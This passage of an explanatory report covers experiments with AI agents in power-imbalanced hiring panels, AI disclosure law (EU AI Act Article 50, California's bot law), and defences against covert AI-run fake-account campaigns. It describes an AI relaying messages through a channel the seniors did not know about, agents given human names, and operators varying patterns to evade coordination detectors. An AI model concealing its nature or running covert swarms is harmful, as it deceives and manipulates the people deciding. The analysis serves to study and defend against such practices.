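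In half the groups, the AI posted a counterargument to the majority after every eight messages. In the other half it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. The researchers expected it to make juniors feel safest, because nobody could tell which objections had come from a person.

| Juniors' average ratings (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments plus relayed messages |
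|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Counterarguments made juniors more satisfied and less marginalised without significantly changing how safe they felt. Relayed messages made all three ratings worse.

The drop in juniors' sense of safety was probably larger than the table shows. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported results for 12 groups with counterarguments. The average and spread of the juniors' safety ratings with the AI are identical in the two papers, so the earlier one appears to describe the same groups and shouldn't count as separate confirmation. It reports that those juniors averaged 3.67 without the AI. Because all 24 juniors averaged 4.25, the 12 in the relay groups must have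 averaged about 4.83. On these figures, the relay lowered juniors' sense of safety by about 1.7 points, while counterarguments alone raised it by 0.4, which was not statistically significant.

The interviews help explain the difference. Seniors gave the AI's messages little weight, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This didn't hurt juniors when the AI had come up with the objection. They still weren't alone in disagreeing, and one participant spoke of no longer being the only person who stood out. But juniors who had sent their own objections through the AI had to watch the seniors dismiss them, and couldn't claim them without giving up their anonymity. Juniors also found the channel tiring, because they had to decide what to send and then wait for the AI's next turn.

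Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, conclude that a system can provide anonymity while destroying authenticity. The relay hid who was objecting, but it also hid that the objection came from a colleague, which might have been the seniors' best reason to listen. Telling the seniors about the channel could restore that reason, but in a group with only one junior it would also reveal whose objection it was.

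Neither version changed what groups decided. The final choice matched the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time across the conditions. Juniors benefit from feeling better about being outvoted, but an employer could easily mistake their satisfaction for influence. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether more dissent would have led to better choices. The ratings are also uncertain because each version had only 12 juniors.

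The counterargument results differ from those of Yan and colleagues, whose undisclosed contrarian agents made people feel much less safe. Disclosure may explain the difference, but the counterargument agent was also gentler. It acknowledged the other side before raising a doubt, often as a question. An experiment would have to vary disclosure and manner separately to show which mattered.

### What disclosure can do

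People usually can't identify an AI member in a short text chat unless it is labeled. With a label, they can discount the agent's opinion or stop worrying about offending it. But they may discount the wrong things. The seniors ignored a junior's real objection because it appeared under the AI's name, while Zvelebilova and colleagues' teams began using the words of an assistant they distrusted.

Good arguments may persuade people about as well with or without an AI label. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking to a human. A label also leaves out much of what a hiring panel needs to know, such as who told the agent to favour B, whether three agents run on the same model, and which notes the agent never received.

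Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires some of this disclosure. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and national authorities can enforce it, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin. *AI Act update*, by Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, says the main rule is that people must be told they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious.

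Article 50 also requires AI systems to mark the text, images and sound they generate in a way that software can detect. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this requirement. That was the only extension for Article 50. The amendment that granted it also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include software for evaluating job applicants.

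The main rule is not limited to public places, so it should cover an agent that talks to the members of a private hiring panel. But the duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system, which must design it to inform people that they are interacting with an AI. A director who gives the agent a human name and adds it to the chat would normally be a deployer, meaning someone who uses the system. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that the deployer's duty for text covers only matters of public interest, and the Act limits it to text published to inform the public. If the director instead consulted the agent alone and pasted its argument into the chat, the other members would never interact with an AI, and the main rule would probably not apply.

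California's bot disclosure law, which took effect in 2019, is much narrower. As passed, it forbids using a bot on a public-facing website or app to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. The law doesn't cover a private panel's discussion, because choosing an employee is neither a sale nor an election. It also doesn't cover the campaign on the recruiters' forum, which is public but only tries to change how people see employment gaps.

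Disclosure laws work best on companies that intend to obey them. People who run covert accounts are already breaking most platforms' rules and won't label those accounts voluntarily. Widespread labelling might even help them if group members come to assume that unlabelled accounts belong to people.

### Protecting online communities

One way a platform can try to limit each person to one account is to require proof of personhood, a digital credential showing that the account belongs to a real and distinct person. In a typical design, an issuer checks someone once, for example with an identity document or an eye scan, and gives them the credential. The person uses it to open an account without revealing their name, and the platform refuses a second account from the same credential. The operator with 34 fake recruiters would need credentials from 34 people.

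This limits how many people an operator can pretend to be but doesn't show who is writing. A verified person can paste in AI text, sell a credential or lose an account to a hacker. If credentials cost $50 each on a black market, the forum campaign would cost $1,700, which would deter a prankster but not a government.

The privacy objections are more serious. An issuer may keep records that link accounts to people, and someone whose eye scan leaks cannot change it like a password. Some cryptographic designs prevent the issuer and the forum from tracing a person's accounts, but members would have to trust that the system follows the design. Millions of people have no official identity document, so a strict requirement to have one would exclude them. It could also silence people who rely on anonymity, such as an employee reporting a manager.

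Platforms can instead look for accounts that act together. The Max Planck Society summarises one proposal to detect "statistically unlikely consensus" and reduce the rewards for fake engagement. Software might flag that the 34 recruiters always like one another's comments, or that their opinions change in the same week. Platforms then don't have to judge whether each comment is true.

Such detection is difficult when fake accounts are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of fake accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real ones. On a forum with 10,000 real members and 34 fake ones, it would flag about 31 fakes and 100 real people, so three quarters of the accusations would be wrong. If the same detector checked only accounts that post regularly, and these were the 34 fakes and 100 of the real people, it would flag about 31 fakes and one real person. A platform can therefore avoid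 many false accusations by checking the most active accounts first.

Software that looks for coordinated accounts may not be able to tell a swarm of AI agents from real people who coordinate, as in a union campaign. To find coordination, a platform has to record who contacts whom and when, which raises privacy problems. Companies have exposed real operations by such patterns, but an operator who varies the patterns is harder to catch. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms working at scale, so nobody has had much chance to test detection against one.

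Liability would make platforms pay for some of the harm that fake accounts cause. This would give them a reason to act against fake activity, which they may otherwise tolerate because it can make a site look busier than it is. A platform facing large penalties might invest in better detection, but it might also delete anything doubtful or demand identity documents from everyone. The effect would depend largely on what a platform must have known for a court to hold it liable.

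### What experts expect to work

*AI swarms and democracy* (Gollwitzer, 2026) reports a survey of expert opinion on these measures. In the first stage, 63 experts from eight fields proposed threats, countermeasures and opportunities. In the second, 47 experts rated the resulting 105 statements, and 44 then re-rated those that had not reached consensus.

The experts considered 29 of the 41 threats likely within two years. They rated false political narratives as the most likely threat, and swayed elections as the most severe but least likely. None of the 39 countermeasures received high ratings for both effectiveness and feasibility. The experts rated platform liability and proof of personhood among the most effective but doubted that either was feasible, more for political than technical reasons.

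These ratings are opinions about measures that mostly don't exist yet at scale. Nobody introduced proof of personhood on some forums and compared them with others, so "effective" here means that experts expect it to work. They could be too optimistic about a measure never tested against a determined opponent, or too pessimistic about politics, which can change quickly after a scandal. People who agree to take a survey about swarms may also take the threat more seriously than their colleagues.

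The method, known as a Delphi study, has a further weakness. Participants usually see a summary of the group's answers before they rate again, so some of the final agreement may come from people moving towards the average, as participants did in Sherif's experiments. The answers are normally anonymous, which reduces the pressure to conform, but an expert who is unsure may still treat the average as evidence.

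Other experts have agreed less. In *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, a survey of 54 specialists, government regulation was the most common choice for the most effective response (30 per cent), but 15 per cent chose it as the least effective.
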